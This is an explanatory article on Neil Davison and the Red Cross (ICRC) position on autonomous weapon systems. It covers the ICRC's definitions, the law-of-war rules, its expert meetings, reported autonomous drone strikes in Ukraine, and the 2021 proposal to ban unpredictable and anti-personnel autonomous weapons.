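# Neil Davison and the Red Cross position on autonomous weapons

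## Who is Neil Davison, and what does the ICRC mean by an autonomous weapon?

Neil Davison is a scientific and policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation in Geneva that promotes the law of war. He works on new weapons technology, especially autonomous weapon systems. The ICRC defines these as weapons that select targets and apply force without human intervention after a person has activated them. It wants a treaty that bans some of these weapons and restricts the others. Davison has argued for such rules in print and has led the ICRC's part in United Nations debates on the subject.

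### Career and writings

Davison trained as a biologist and then took a PhD in Peace Studies. According to a 2020 speaker biography from AMLD, a machine-learning conference in Lausanne, Davison researched arms control at the University of Bradford, advised on security and diplomacy policy in a senior post at the Royal Society, Britain's national science academy, and joined the ICRC's arms unit in 2011. The biography does not mention "non-lethal" weapons, but an article by Davison in The Strategist, an Australian commentary site, covers a closely related subject, the interest of armies and police forces in anaesthetics and sedatives as weapons.

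The 2020 biography is the latest dated profile that places Davison at the ICRC. Two undated pages suggest Davison was still there in about 2021 or later. Just Security, a law and policy site, says Davison has represented the ICRC at disarmament talks "over the past 10 years", and an ICRC explainer in Davison's name repeats proposals the organisation made in May 2021.

The ICRC dates from 1863. *International Committee of the Red Cross*, a short profile from the Unitarian Universalist Association, describes it as independent and neutral, with some 16,000 staff and funding mainly from governments and national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. The ICRC cannot make law, and its interpretations of the law carry weight with governments but do not bind them. States listen to it on weapons partly because they wrote its role into the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and partly because its staff work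 where the weapons are used. It has also pressed for limits on anti-personnel mines, blinding lasers and cluster munitions, and states agreed treaties on all three.

Much of the Red Cross case on autonomous weapons appeared under the institution's name, but Davison signed some of the texts. These include the legal chapter in a 2017 collection by Gill, Davison and colleagues from the UN's disarmament office, and an April 2018 post on the ICRC blog about an ethical basis for human control. The explainer *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* is also by Davison, though it mostly sets out what the ICRC thinks. Davison wrote a major June 2020 report on limits to autonomy with Vincent Boulanin, Netta Goussac and Moa Peldán Carlsson for the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

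The ICRC as a body issued the reports on its 2014 and 2016 expert meetings, a 2018 paper on ethics, a 2019 paper on the technical side of human control, the May 2021 position, and the papers that followed it in 2025 and 2026. Davison's part in these is only partly documented. The 2020 biography shows that Davison led the ICRC's contribution to the UN debates, but presenting the institution's views does not prove that Davison drafted them. The closest evidence of a link is that the 2018 ethics paper has the same date, 3 April, and almost the same title as Davison's blog post. This suggests that Davison contributed to the paper, but not how much.

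### From activation to strike

The ICRC's May 2021 position on autonomous weapon systems defines them as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". This definition is based on a sequence of four steps.

1. A person activates or launches the weapon.
2. Sensors take readings from the surroundings, such as an image, a radar return or the sound of a ship's engine.
3. Software compares the readings with a target profile, the stored pattern that they must match to trigger a strike. Davison's examples are the shape of a military vehicle and the movement of a person.
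4. When the readings match, the weapon strikes, and nobody checks the match first.

A munition might circle over a stretch of countryside and dive on anything shaped like a tank. At launch the operator knows the target profile, the search area and the time limit, but not which tank will come into view, if any does, when or where it will appear, or who will be standing next to it. The operator also cannot be sure that the matching object will be a tank. Davison asks how the user can know that the shape which triggers the strike will belong to a military vehicle "and not a civilian car". *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, a 2025 ICRC position paper, likewise says that the user does not know the exact target, time or place of a strike.

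The definition depends on what the person does, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A landmine therefore qualifies, even with no computer in it. A drone that uses extensive artificial intelligence (AI) does not qualify if a pilot picks each target. Nor does a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data or suggests targets for a person who then decides.

In a 2012 directive, the US Department of Defense defined autonomous weapons in words close to the ICRC's but created a separate class of "semi-autonomous" weapons. A speaker at the ICRC's 2014 meeting included in that class homing munitions that fly to a chosen location and search there for a pre-programmed type of target, such as tanks. The same munitions seem autonomous under the ICRC's wording, because no person has selected the individual tank. Such differences in definition determine how many existing weapons a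 treaty would cover.

### The rules an attacker must follow

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, protects civilians and fighters who can no longer fight, and limits weapons and tactics. The dispute over autonomous weapons turns on five of its rules:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
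- Precautions in attack: they must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.
- Protection of those *hors de combat*: nobody may attack a person who is out of the fight through wounds, sickness, capture or surrender.
- Legal review: a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must check whether international law would forbid its use.

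None of these rules mentions autonomy. In 2014, the ICRC asked governments whether a person can still obey them after handing the last steps of an attack to sensors and software.

### Two expert meetings

The first meeting, held in Geneva on 26–28 March 2014, brought together 21 states, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and the United Kingdom, and 13 independent experts in fields such as robotics, law and ethics. Participants spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks. In its *Report of the ICRC Expert Meeting*, the ICRC (2014) cautioned that the points it listed did not necessarily reflect agreement.

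There was little dispute on some matters. IHL already governed these weapons. Some weapons with autonomy in what the ICRC called the "critical functions", selecting and attacking targets, were already in service. Programming a machine to make the qualitative judgements that distinction, proportionality and precautions require was beyond the technology then available and, according to the report, unlikely to become possible in the foreseeable future. There was also no standard method for testing autonomous systems, so legal reviewers had no reliable way to do their job. Participants recognised that human control mattered but were much less clear about what it consisted of. They were divided on whether existing law was enough.

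On 15–16 March 2016, the ICRC gathered 20 states and 14 experts in Versoix, outside Geneva, to discuss weapons already in use. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), experience with these weapons could show where the limits on autonomy should lie. Some participants objected that the ICRC's working definition was too broad for regulation because it included weapons that states regarded as lawful. The ICRC replied that it was not proposing to ban everything the definition covered. It wanted one category because every weapon in it raises the same questions: whether the weapon can select and attack targets lawfully in the circumstances of its use, whether anyone can be held responsible for a violation, and whether its use is ethically acceptable.

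Much of the 2016 discussion concerned predictability, meaning knowledge of how a machine will function in a given setting. One speaker thought mobility was the feature most likely to reduce predictability, since a moving weapon encounters surroundings that its designers did not foresee. Several participants were more worried about machine learning, in which software builds its own model of a task from data. One found it hard to see how a weapon that changed its own functioning could pass a legal review, because each change would in principle make it a new weapon and require a new review.

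### What existing weapons taught

Mines are the simplest autonomous weapons. Davison calls them "rudimentary autonomous weapons" because the victim or vehicle sets them off, possibly long after the person who laid them has left. The harm mines did to civilians led states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

Air defence has a better record. At the 2016 meeting, a speaker described C-RAM, a system that protects military bases by shooting down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It can detect, track, select and fire on targets by itself, within tight limits. Its computer uses constant updates on civilian flight paths and friendly aircraft to work out where it may fire. Its rounds destroy themselves if they miss. A commander decides when to switch the system on, watches it, and can switch it off. The speaker knew of no reported civilian harm in eleven years. Another speaker, discussing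 similar systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, acknowledged cases in which friendly aircraft were mistaken for threats. A participant asked whether the speed of such systems left a human any realistic time to step in. The reply was that C-RAM ran only for limited periods, which reduces the exposure but doesn't establish whether a human would have time to intervene.

Loitering munitions are closer to the drones of current wars. They fly over a set area for a set time, search with on-board sensors and attack what matches their stored signatures. Several models discussed in 2016 left an operator to choose the target and decide whether to attack. According to Davison, those that select and attack targets without an operator have generally struck clear military targets, such as radars and tanks, in places with few civilians.

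Automated "sentry" guns, which guard borders and perimeters, were the difficult case because they target people. Speakers in 2014 said that some had an autonomous mode. In 2016 a speaker said that one such gun, Sentry Tech, fired only by remote control, and a participant said the same of South Korean models. These accounts could both be true if the guns had an autonomous mode that armies chose not to use.

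On this evidence, air-defence systems and loitering munitions were tolerable mostly because they had narrow tasks, targeted military objects, operated in simple surroundings, and had a person able to intervene. The software could not weigh civilian harm in any of these cases, but its users sent it where there was little risk of such harm. Using the same technology in a town or against people removes that protection, so a good safety record over an airbase is poor evidence of how the weapon will behave in those uses.

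### Autonomous weapons in use in 2026

In June the ICRC wrote in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that these weapons "are already a reality". Yet on 25 August the Associated Press reported in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed their use on the battlefield. The difference is probably due to the breadth of the ICRC definition, which includes air-defence guns that have been in service for years. The two organisations had not confirmed the use of what the phrase "killer robot" brings to mind, a mobile weapon that finds its own human victims or its own targets in a city.

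Two reports from the war in Ukraine concern weapons of that kind. The first came out in June 2026 and describes a test around mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that ten Ukrainian drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets with on-board AI and killed Russian soldiers. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that the drones sent back no video and would kill everything they found in the area, and that the company had not repeated the trial. The evidence that the deaths occurred as described is weak, because there is no footage and the only witness has an interest in the story. If they did occur that way, the drones had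 no evident means of sparing a soldier who was wounded or surrendering.

The second report is supported by physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, lists the reasons Ukrainian experts think the drones flew and aimed themselves. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signal. About six flew together, and none transmitted. They used a small Nvidia computer, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. Its unencrypted memory held terrain images and code showing which kinds of object the system had learned to attack. According to this account, an operator chose the filling station, and the drone was meant to pick a target there, such as a propane tank.

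All of these findings come from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but their article does not mention the wreckage of the one that killed people. The evidence that this type of drone can operate autonomously is therefore good, but the evidence that it did so on the fatal flight is slightly weaker. The deaths are also poor evidence about machine recognition, because a person had chosen to attack a filling station and the drone missed it. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to steer around a building and exploded short of its target.

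A speaker at the 2014 meeting had foreseen something like this. The speaker said that a weapon fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets was already possible for anyone prepared to accept a high rate of failures and accidents, and that civilian technology would be relatively easy to turn into weapons.

Such flights were still experiments in the summer of 2026. Both armies used machine vision on a large scale only in the last stretch of an attack, to hold a target that an operator had already chosen, a use that falls outside the ICRC definition. Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing autonomous weapons over Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine was also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. By late August nobody had reported deaths from the Crimean tests.

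## Why does Davison say the law of war requires human control?

Davison argues that the law of war makes people responsible for judging each attack, which they cannot do if they cannot foresee its effects. The fullest version of this argument under Davison's own name is *Autonomous weapon systems under international humanitarian law* (2017), the legal chapter in the collection by Gill and colleagues. It came out that November for the first meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Davison acknowledges drawing on earlier ICRC documents, so the reasoning is also the ICRC's.

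### From legal duty to human control

Davison's argument begins with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, which bind those who plan, decide on and carry out an attack. Combatants must obey these rules and answer for violations, and Davison holds that they cannot transfer either duty to "a machine, computer program or weapon system". In 2019 the states in the GGE affirmed that accountability stays with humans. But human responsibility does not by itself show that the law requires human control, because a soldier who lays a mine is responsible for it despite having no control over it afterwards.

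Davison points out that the duties apply to each particular attack. Commanders must decide whether the target is a military objective, whether the civilian harm they expect from that attack is excessive, and whether to call it off because something has changed. They cannot decide any of this just from knowing that a weapon usually hits tanks.

Davison concludes that the weapon and the way people use it must leave them able to make those judgements. The chapter gives the example of a mobile weapon that searches a wide area for a long time without supervision or a communications link. Davison doubts that people who cannot know where or when it will strike could tell civilians from fighters, weigh proportionality or take precautions if circumstances changed.

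Users of autonomous weapons need foresight, which Davison divides into predictability and reliability. Predictability covers the weapon's effects as well as its functioning, and reliability is knowledge of how consistently it functions as intended. A munition could reliably find tank shapes every time, yet its user might still be unable to predict whether the tank will be next to a school. Because the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge the attack earlier than someone who can see the target, Davison wants legal reviewers to demand a very high level of confidence before they approve the weapon.

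Davison concludes that some human control will always be necessary and that the law therefore limits autonomy. He does not say where the limit is, and ends the chapter by asking states to work that out.

### Control at three stages

Davison describes three points at which people can exercise control. During development, engineers design and program the weapon and test it in realistic surroundings, and the armed forces write limits into its instructions. Davison's example is the "active protection" system on an armoured vehicle, which shoots at incoming rockets. Its makers have to test it under the conditions it will meet, and the army may allow its use only where its effects are predictable.

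At activation, a commander decides to use the weapon for a particular purpose. The commander needs to know how it works and what is around it, especially any civilians. Several settings are chosen at this point or earlier: the task, the type of target, the munition, the environment, how far the weapon may move, how long it runs, and how closely someone watches it.

During operation, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but a person may still be able to intervene. With some C-RAM systems, an operator can check the projectile on a screen and cancel the shot. Davison considers this control necessary when earlier controls are not enough to keep the attack lawful. A stationary, supervised system with one task and a short running time might therefore be lawful, while a weapon that roams unsupervised and adapts to different targets might not be.

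The stages also affect who can be punished. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces whatever weapon they use. Convicting an individual is harder, because serious violations generally require knowledge or intent. The programmer may not have known where the weapon would be used, and the commander may not have known what it would strike. Davison thinks a commander could still be guilty of recklessness for activating a weapon whose effects nobody could reasonably predict. This leaves a gap when a commander took reasonable care but the weapon killed civilians anyway. Other weapons can leave the same gap, but it grows as the user knows less about each strike.

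### Where the argument is weakest

The chapter gives no test for how much foresight is enough. Davison asks for "a high level of confidence", but all commanders work with uncertainty. An artillery crew shelling a crossroads does not know who will be there when the shell lands. An autonomous weapon adds uncertainty about what it will hit, where and when. That is a good reason for more caution, but it does not show how much uncertainty the law allows.

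Human responsibility for legal judgements also does not always require control after launch. Suppose a commander picks a well-tested weapon, an empty stretch of sea and a one-hour limit. The commander may already have made every judgement the law requires by the time of launch, in which case nobody needs to watch the weapon afterwards. Davison accepts this, since the chapter calls for supervision only where earlier measures fall short. "Human control" can then mean no more than careful planning, which is less than the phrase suggests. Even a government that thinks existing law is enough could agree to human control in this sense.

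### The 2020 report

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues tried to turn the principle into practical measures. SIPRI and the ICRC held a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, funded by the Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries. The 29 speakers and participants named in the report included specialists in law, robotics and military affairs. They worked through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, varying factors such as the target profile, the sensors and the presence of civilians. The four authors then added their own research. Their conclusions are not the official view of either organisation.

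Workshop participants disagreed about whether the law will always require human judgement. Some held that technology alone sets the limit, so a sufficiently sophisticated weapon could take on more of the task and leave its user less to do during an attack. Others held that the law requires people to make judgements however good the machine becomes, because proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, and no formula converts one into the other. The authors did not resolve this disagreement. They observed that both groups accepted the same three kinds of control in practice, the first as a remedy for the limits of today's technology and the second as a permanent requirement. This agreement is useful, but it might not last if the technology improves.

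**Control over the weapon's parameters** means that the user or designer limits the target profile, the search area, the running time and the force of the munition, and adds a fail-safe that shuts the weapon down if it leaves its area. These limits work best for objects that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles, and badly for objects such as a bridge, which may be a lawful target while troops are crossing it but not an hour later.

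**Control over the environment** means keeping civilians away from the weapon. Armed forces can use the weapon where there are no civilians, or declare an exclusion zone, put up barriers and broadcast warnings. This is easier at sea and in the air than in a town. Fences and signs around minefields are an older version of this method, but they failed to protect civilians well enough.

**Control through human supervision**, which the report calls human–machine interaction, lets a person watch the weapon and stop it. Boulanin and colleagues thought the law would require this in all but the most static and predictable settings. They also explained why supervision often fails. People pay less attention to a machine that usually works, and may distrust one that gives false alarms. If they have to take over suddenly, they may not understand the situation in time. The commander of the American Patriot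 air-defence system described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The system was involved in two attacks on friendly forces in Iraq in 2003 because of this difficulty in taking over suddenly.

Supervision also takes staff. The report cites a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which requires one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people by this rule, and six such drones need thirteen. An army that buys autonomous drones to save on operators is unlikely to accept that ratio, and an enemy can jam the link the supervisors depend on. For these reasons, the authors expected most uses to need all three kinds of control together.

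They expressed the overall aim as a two-part test. The user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place of use, and must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in each attack. The first part is clearer than Davison's language in 2017 but still has no threshold for certainty. In SIPRI's announcement of the report, Davison said that "strict constraints will be needed" to avoid serious risks for civilians and fighters.

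### A worked example

An invented case shows how the first two kinds of control reduce risk. A munition carrying several small warheads searches for military trucks in an area that 300 civilian vehicles cross each hour. It mistakes 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a military truck, and it strikes every vehicle it identifies as one. The user can let it search the whole area for six hours, or a tenth of the area for 20 minutes. Traffic is spread evenly, so a tenth of the area has a tenth of the vehicles.

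| | Wide search | Narrow search |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles per hour | 300 | 30 |
| Running time | 6 hours | 20 minutes |
| Civilian vehicles scanned | 1,800 | 10 |
| Expected wrong strikes | 1.8 | 0.01 |

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 83% in the wide search and 1% in the narrow one, with the same recognition software. To reduce the wide search's risk to 1% through software alone, the makers would have to cut the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 180,000.

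The calculation doesn't account for changing conditions. If people start to flee along the road and traffic rises to 1,500 vehicles an hour, the wide search gives 9 expected wrong strikes. The error rate itself may come from tests in clear weather and be much worse in dust or at night. Errors can also be correlated. If the software always mistakes one model of van for a military truck, the long-run average may still be 1 in 1,000, but the weapon would strike a convoy of those vans one after another.

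Supervision could lower the figures, but only if the operator has clear information and enough time. An operator who catches half the errors would reduce 1.8 to 0.9. The calculation also leaves out civilians inside or beside a correctly identified target. It doesn't show whether the attack is lawful, because the law sets no acceptable number of wrong strikes and the table doesn't include the military advantage.

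### The ICRC's later reading of the rules on attack

In an institutional position paper of October 2025, reissued with edits in March 2026, the ICRC gave a stricter account of the foresight a user needs. The paper first addresses when an attack begins. If the attack began only when the weapon found a target, no person could judge it at that moment. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that starts when a person activates the weapon. The 2020 report took the same view. The ICRC finds support in the CCW's rules on mines, under which several duties apply from the moment someone lays the mine. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this.

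The ICRC concludes from this that users must make sure in advance that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, whatever triggers them, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. They have to allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike, and the only practical way to do this is to limit the number of things that could happen.

For distinction, this means choosing targets whose legal status will probably not change. A tank is a military objective by nature. A civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed is a target only while they are using it, and similar trucks may be carrying families away from the fighting. The ICRC says it would be an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against a type of military vehicle when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The wide search in the invented example would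 be unlawful on this reading. The narrow search is harder to classify, since a 1% chance is foreseeable but hardly expected. The ICRC's proposed rules would prohibit it anyway, because they would confine these weapons to places without civilians.

Proportionality is harder still to judge, because both the expected civilian harm and the military advantage can change after launch. A tank in an empty field and a tank beside a block of flats may give the same sensor reading, but the expected civilian harm is very different. The value of destroying the tank also depends on what is happening in the battle. Some states assess military advantage over an attack as a whole, and the ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as several munitions sent against the radars of one air-defence system. It does not accept adding up the benefits of unrelated strikes to excuse the harm from one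 of them.

The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions to protect civilians. If the weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, and the commander could feasibly have used a slower one that allowed intervention, the law may require the slower weapon. A self-deactivation device helps but does not by itself meet the duty to take precautions. This argument goes beyond the 2017 chapter because it compares the autonomous weapon with the alternatives. Even a carefully limited autonomous weapon might be unlawful if a remotely piloted drone could do the same job with less danger to civilians.

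A literal duty to guarantee every possible strike would forbid almost any weapon, since any weapon can malfunction. The words "reasonably foreseeable" prevent that result, but they bring back the problem in Davison's chapter of how much foresight is enough. The ICRC's reading is a serious interpretation but not settled law. SIPRI (2023) reported that how IHL applies to these weapons was still unclear or disputed in some respects.

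### Decision-support systems

The same duties apply when software only recommends a target. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), the ICRC called for a "human-centred approach" to military AI, including such software. It said that faster analysis of more information could help people obey the law and reduce the danger to civilians, but that the same systems could also lead to worse decisions because their output may be unpredictable, biased or impossible to explain. The ICRC wanted people to keep control over decisions with serious consequences for life, including decisions about detention as well as attack. It suggested that systems may have to work at "human speed" so that users have time to think.

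The ICRC's 2025–26 paper leaves out AI decision-support systems and refers readers to its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General on military AI. But the paper's central legal claim, that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and whether a machine's process is good enough to rely on, applies equally to a commander with a list of suggested targets. ICRC staff have also questioned the benefits of these systems on the organisation's blog, though blog posts are not formal ICRC positions. In *Algorithms of war*, Stewart and Hinds (2023) examined claims that AI support would reduce civilian harm and speed up decisions. Zhou and Greipl later warned in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* that the way these systems work could erode human judgement.

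Several things can lead a person to approve a suggestion without judging it. The screen may show only the evidence that the software selected, with no way to see why it chose this target. The person may trust the system because it has been right before, a tendency called automation bias. There may also be too little time, since an officer with fifty suggestions and ten minutes has twelve seconds for each. The officer may also feel that the machine is responsible, which the ICRC calls a "moral buffer". Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that bias could be especially hard to manage when armies use such software in unfamiliar cultures to identify fighters who wear no uniform and live among civilians.

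The officer's approval counts as judgement only if the officer has independent information about the target and its surroundings, time to consider it, and a real chance to refuse. Boulanin and colleagues warned that where people only rubber-stamp the machine's choice, the system could be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. This is a problem for the ICRC's definition, which depends on whether a person intervenes before the strike. An army could add an approval button to an autonomous weapon and say that the definition no longer covers it, even though the person pressing it knows no more about the target than before.

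## Why ban unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people?

Davison and the ICRC read existing law as requiring users to foresee what an autonomous weapon will do, but the law does not specify how much foresight is enough. In May 2021 the ICRC proposed settling part of that question with a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and limit all the others.

### The position of 12 May 2021

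Two months earlier, Davison had been less definite. Byrne (2021), in *Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, interviewed Davison on 3 March for a podcast by SafeGround, a small disarmament group. Davison said the ICRC had been calling for internationally agreed limits for about five years, and described the three kinds of control in the 2020 report. Davison did not call for a ban, and described separating weapons that target people from weapons that target objects as only "one way" of limiting targets. Davison said most states wanted binding rules and others preferred policy standards or best practices, but did not say which the ICRC preferred.

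The ICRC chose a side ten weeks later. Its president, Peter Maurer, announced the new position at a virtual briefing. Maurer, in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, said the ICRC was now convinced that the limits should be legally binding. The ICRC recommended that states prohibit:

1. unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained";
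2. anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those "designed or used to apply force against persons".

For all other autonomous weapons it recommended a combination of four kinds of limit:

- on the types of target, such as allowing only military objectives by nature;
- on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, partly so that people can judge and control a specific attack;
- on the situations of use, such as allowing only places where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
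- on the way people and machines work together, notably so that someone can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

Maurer gave an example of what the limits should prevent. A weapon meant to strike troop transports reacts to civilian buses of a similar shape and starts striking every bus over a wide area, and its user cannot stop it.

In 2021 the ICRC gave the restriction to military objectives by nature and the exclusion of civilians only as examples of possible limits. By its 2025–26 position paper, it had dropped the words "such as" and treated both as requirements. It kept the two bans and also wanted a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism in any weapon that people cannot feasibly supervise. In August, Al-Monitor (2026) quoted Gisel of the ICRC as calling the two banned categories "the most unacceptable" and stressing that the organisation did not want to ban all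 autonomous weapons.

Weapons that are indiscriminate by nature are already illegal, so a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would mostly clarify which ones belong in that category. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, however, would be a new rule. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using them would not carry a significant risk of violations. This is a weaker claim than saying that every such use is already unlawful.

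### Why effects are hard to predict

Davison told Byrne that the consequences of using any autonomous weapon are "always unpredictable to a degree", so a ban on unpredictable weapons has to separate tolerable from intolerable uncertainty. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes predictability in a narrow sense, knowing how a system carries out its task, from predictability in a broad sense, knowing what the outcome will be. The paper followed a round table with independent experts in June 2018 and drew on experience with civilian machines.

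A pressure mine is predictable in the narrow sense that engineers know exactly what sets it off, but unpredictable in the broad sense that nobody knows who will step on it. All autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable in this broad sense because their surroundings trigger them.

Machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense. The model it produces is often a "black box", meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. If it classifies a shape as a tank, they cannot see why. Testers can count its errors but may not be able to work out what causes them, so they cannot easily predict where the next ones will occur. The ICRC noted that image-recognition software does not understand meaning or context and makes mistakes that a person never would.

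If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood in mud and most of the civilian lorries stood on tarmac, the software might learn to recognise mud. It would do well in tests with similar pictures but fail among farm vehicles in mud. This is a form of bias, and an enemy who discovered it could exploit it. In the explainer, Davison mentions bias by race, gender and sex, which has been a concern with machine-learning systems in policing. That kind of bias matters most in a weapon that targets people.

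Some systems also keep learning during use, which makes it harder for the user to predict what they will do and undermines any earlier legal review. Davison asks how a user could be reasonably certain that an attack by such a weapon would be lawful.

The 2025–26 paper adds swarms, in which the interaction of many machines can produce behaviour that nobody designed. The ICRC argues that a commander would have only probabilities to go on, and finds it hard to accept that these are enough to anticipate the effects. As it stands, this argument would also count against artillery, because gunners rely on probabilities to estimate where shells will land. The better objection is that tests give reliable probabilities only for conditions like the test's, and a swarm in combat may meet very different ones.

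In June 2026 the ICRC singled out "non-deterministic" AI, which can respond differently to the same input, and said it "exponentially increases unpredictability". It gave no measurement to support "exponentially". A deterministic model can be just as dangerous if it makes the same hidden mistake every time.

### How much machine learning the ban would cover

Davison says the ban should include weapons that learn targets during use "and perhaps machine learning-controlled autonomous weapons in general". The formal position does not mention any technology. Its background paper names machine learning as a notable cause of opacity, and says that people could not reasonably determine whether an opaque weapon is lawful. The 2025–26 paper says that weapons with machine learning are "likely" to have unpredictable effects. The ban would therefore clearly cover weapons that change their targeting during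 an attack. The ICRC has expressed strong suspicion of other machine-learning weapons but has not set a rule for them.

The difficult case is a model that engineers train, test and then lock. A munition might, for example, use one to recognise a single class of warship, far from any shipping lane. Nobody can fully explain how the model works, but its effects in that setting may be quite predictable. Under the 2021 wording, which concerns effects, the munition has a reasonable chance of being legal. It would probably not meet the ICRC's closing recommendations of 2025–26, under which users should be able to understand, predict and explain the weapon's "functioning and effects".

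The main text of the 2025–26 paper would ban weapons whose effects people cannot understand, predict "and" explain, while its summary has "or". Taken literally, the "and" wording bans a weapon that fails any one of these three tests, while the "or" wording bans only a weapon that fails all three. The difference is probably unintended, but the drafters of a treaty would have to choose one wording.

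One reason to require explanation as well as prediction is that if a weapon strikes a civilian bus, investigators need to find out why before they can hold anyone responsible. But existing law forbids weapons that users cannot direct or limit, not weapons that they cannot explain. The more weight the ban puts on explanation, the further it goes beyond current law and the more weapons it affects. Image recognition now depends largely on machine learning, so a broad reading could cover most weapons that search for targets with a camera.

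### Could the machine be more accurate than a soldier?

The ICRC reported in 2021 that supporters of autonomous weapons claim these weapons will be more precise and "better than humans" at complying with the law. A supporter could add that a weapon's opacity does not matter much if it makes very few mistakes in thousands of trials. Soldiers are hard to predict too, and they get tired and frightened.

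The ICRC answers that a person is using a weapon in either case, so the proper comparison is between people who attack targets they have chosen and people who activate a weapon without choosing its specific targets. The ICRC holds that the second group will always find it harder to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects.

A weapon that makes fewer recognition errors per vehicle can still make more wrong strikes. In a hypothetical example, a drone pilot looks at 20 civilian vehicles in an hour, mistakes 5% of them for military ones and attacks those, which makes one wrong strike. An autonomous weapon mistakes only 0.5%, but it scans 1,000 civilian vehicles in the same hour and makes five wrong strikes. If its user could confine it to the pilot's 20 vehicles, the expected number would fall to 0.1. Autonomy can therefore increase wrong strikes even with better recognition, as the ICRC fears,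 but the ICRC's unqualified statement that autonomous weapons "weaken precision and accuracy" is too strong for a tightly confined weapon.

Good test results are also less reassuring in war than in civilian life. Makers of autopilots and industrial robots can test them in conditions close to normal use, and they still have to meet strict standards for supervision and predictability. In war, an enemy will try to hack, deceive or jam the weapon, so the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable there.

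In June 2026 the ICRC added that the most technologically sophisticated conflicts of the day had brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair warning against trusting promises about new weapons, but it is weak evidence about autonomous weapons in particular, because people chose the targets in most of the attacks in those conflicts.

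The ICRC's most practical reply is that armed forces can have more precise weapons and still choose the targets themselves. Maurer said the proposed rules would not stop them from using digital technology to increase precision or to help people decide. The reply is weaker when an enemy cuts the link between operator and drone, because only an autonomous weapon can then carry on. The proposed rules would still allow a predictable autonomous weapon then, but only against military objects, away from civilians and within the other limits.

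### The ethical case against targeting people

The ICRC's ethical argument starts from the Martens clause, a provision of the law of war under which people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, from the Italian research centre L'Osservatorio, summarises humanitarian agencies' main concerns as the loss of human agency, the erosion of moral responsibility and the loss of human dignity.

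Agency concerns the person who uses the weapon. Davison told Byrne that machine calculations will never be equivalent to human judgement, because people have legal obligations and moral responsibilities, while machines are inanimate objects. If he is right, better software cannot solve the problem. A decision to kill needs "effective human deliberation", and Davison said that without it, nobody has made a morally responsible decision.

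The dignity argument is about the person killed by an anti-personnel autonomous weapon, who dies because sensor readings matched a general pattern. The ICRC calls this "death by algorithm". It also points to the loss of restraint, since the weapon fires when it finds a match, while a soldier may decide to spare an enemy he is legally allowed to kill.

These concerns did not immediately lead the ICRC to call for a ban. Its ethics paper of April 2018 concluded that they could have far-reaching consequences, "perhaps precluding" anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 went further in 2019. Its paper *Targeting people* argued for a prohibition and noted growing concern about algorithmic bias. In May 2021 the ICRC also recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people.

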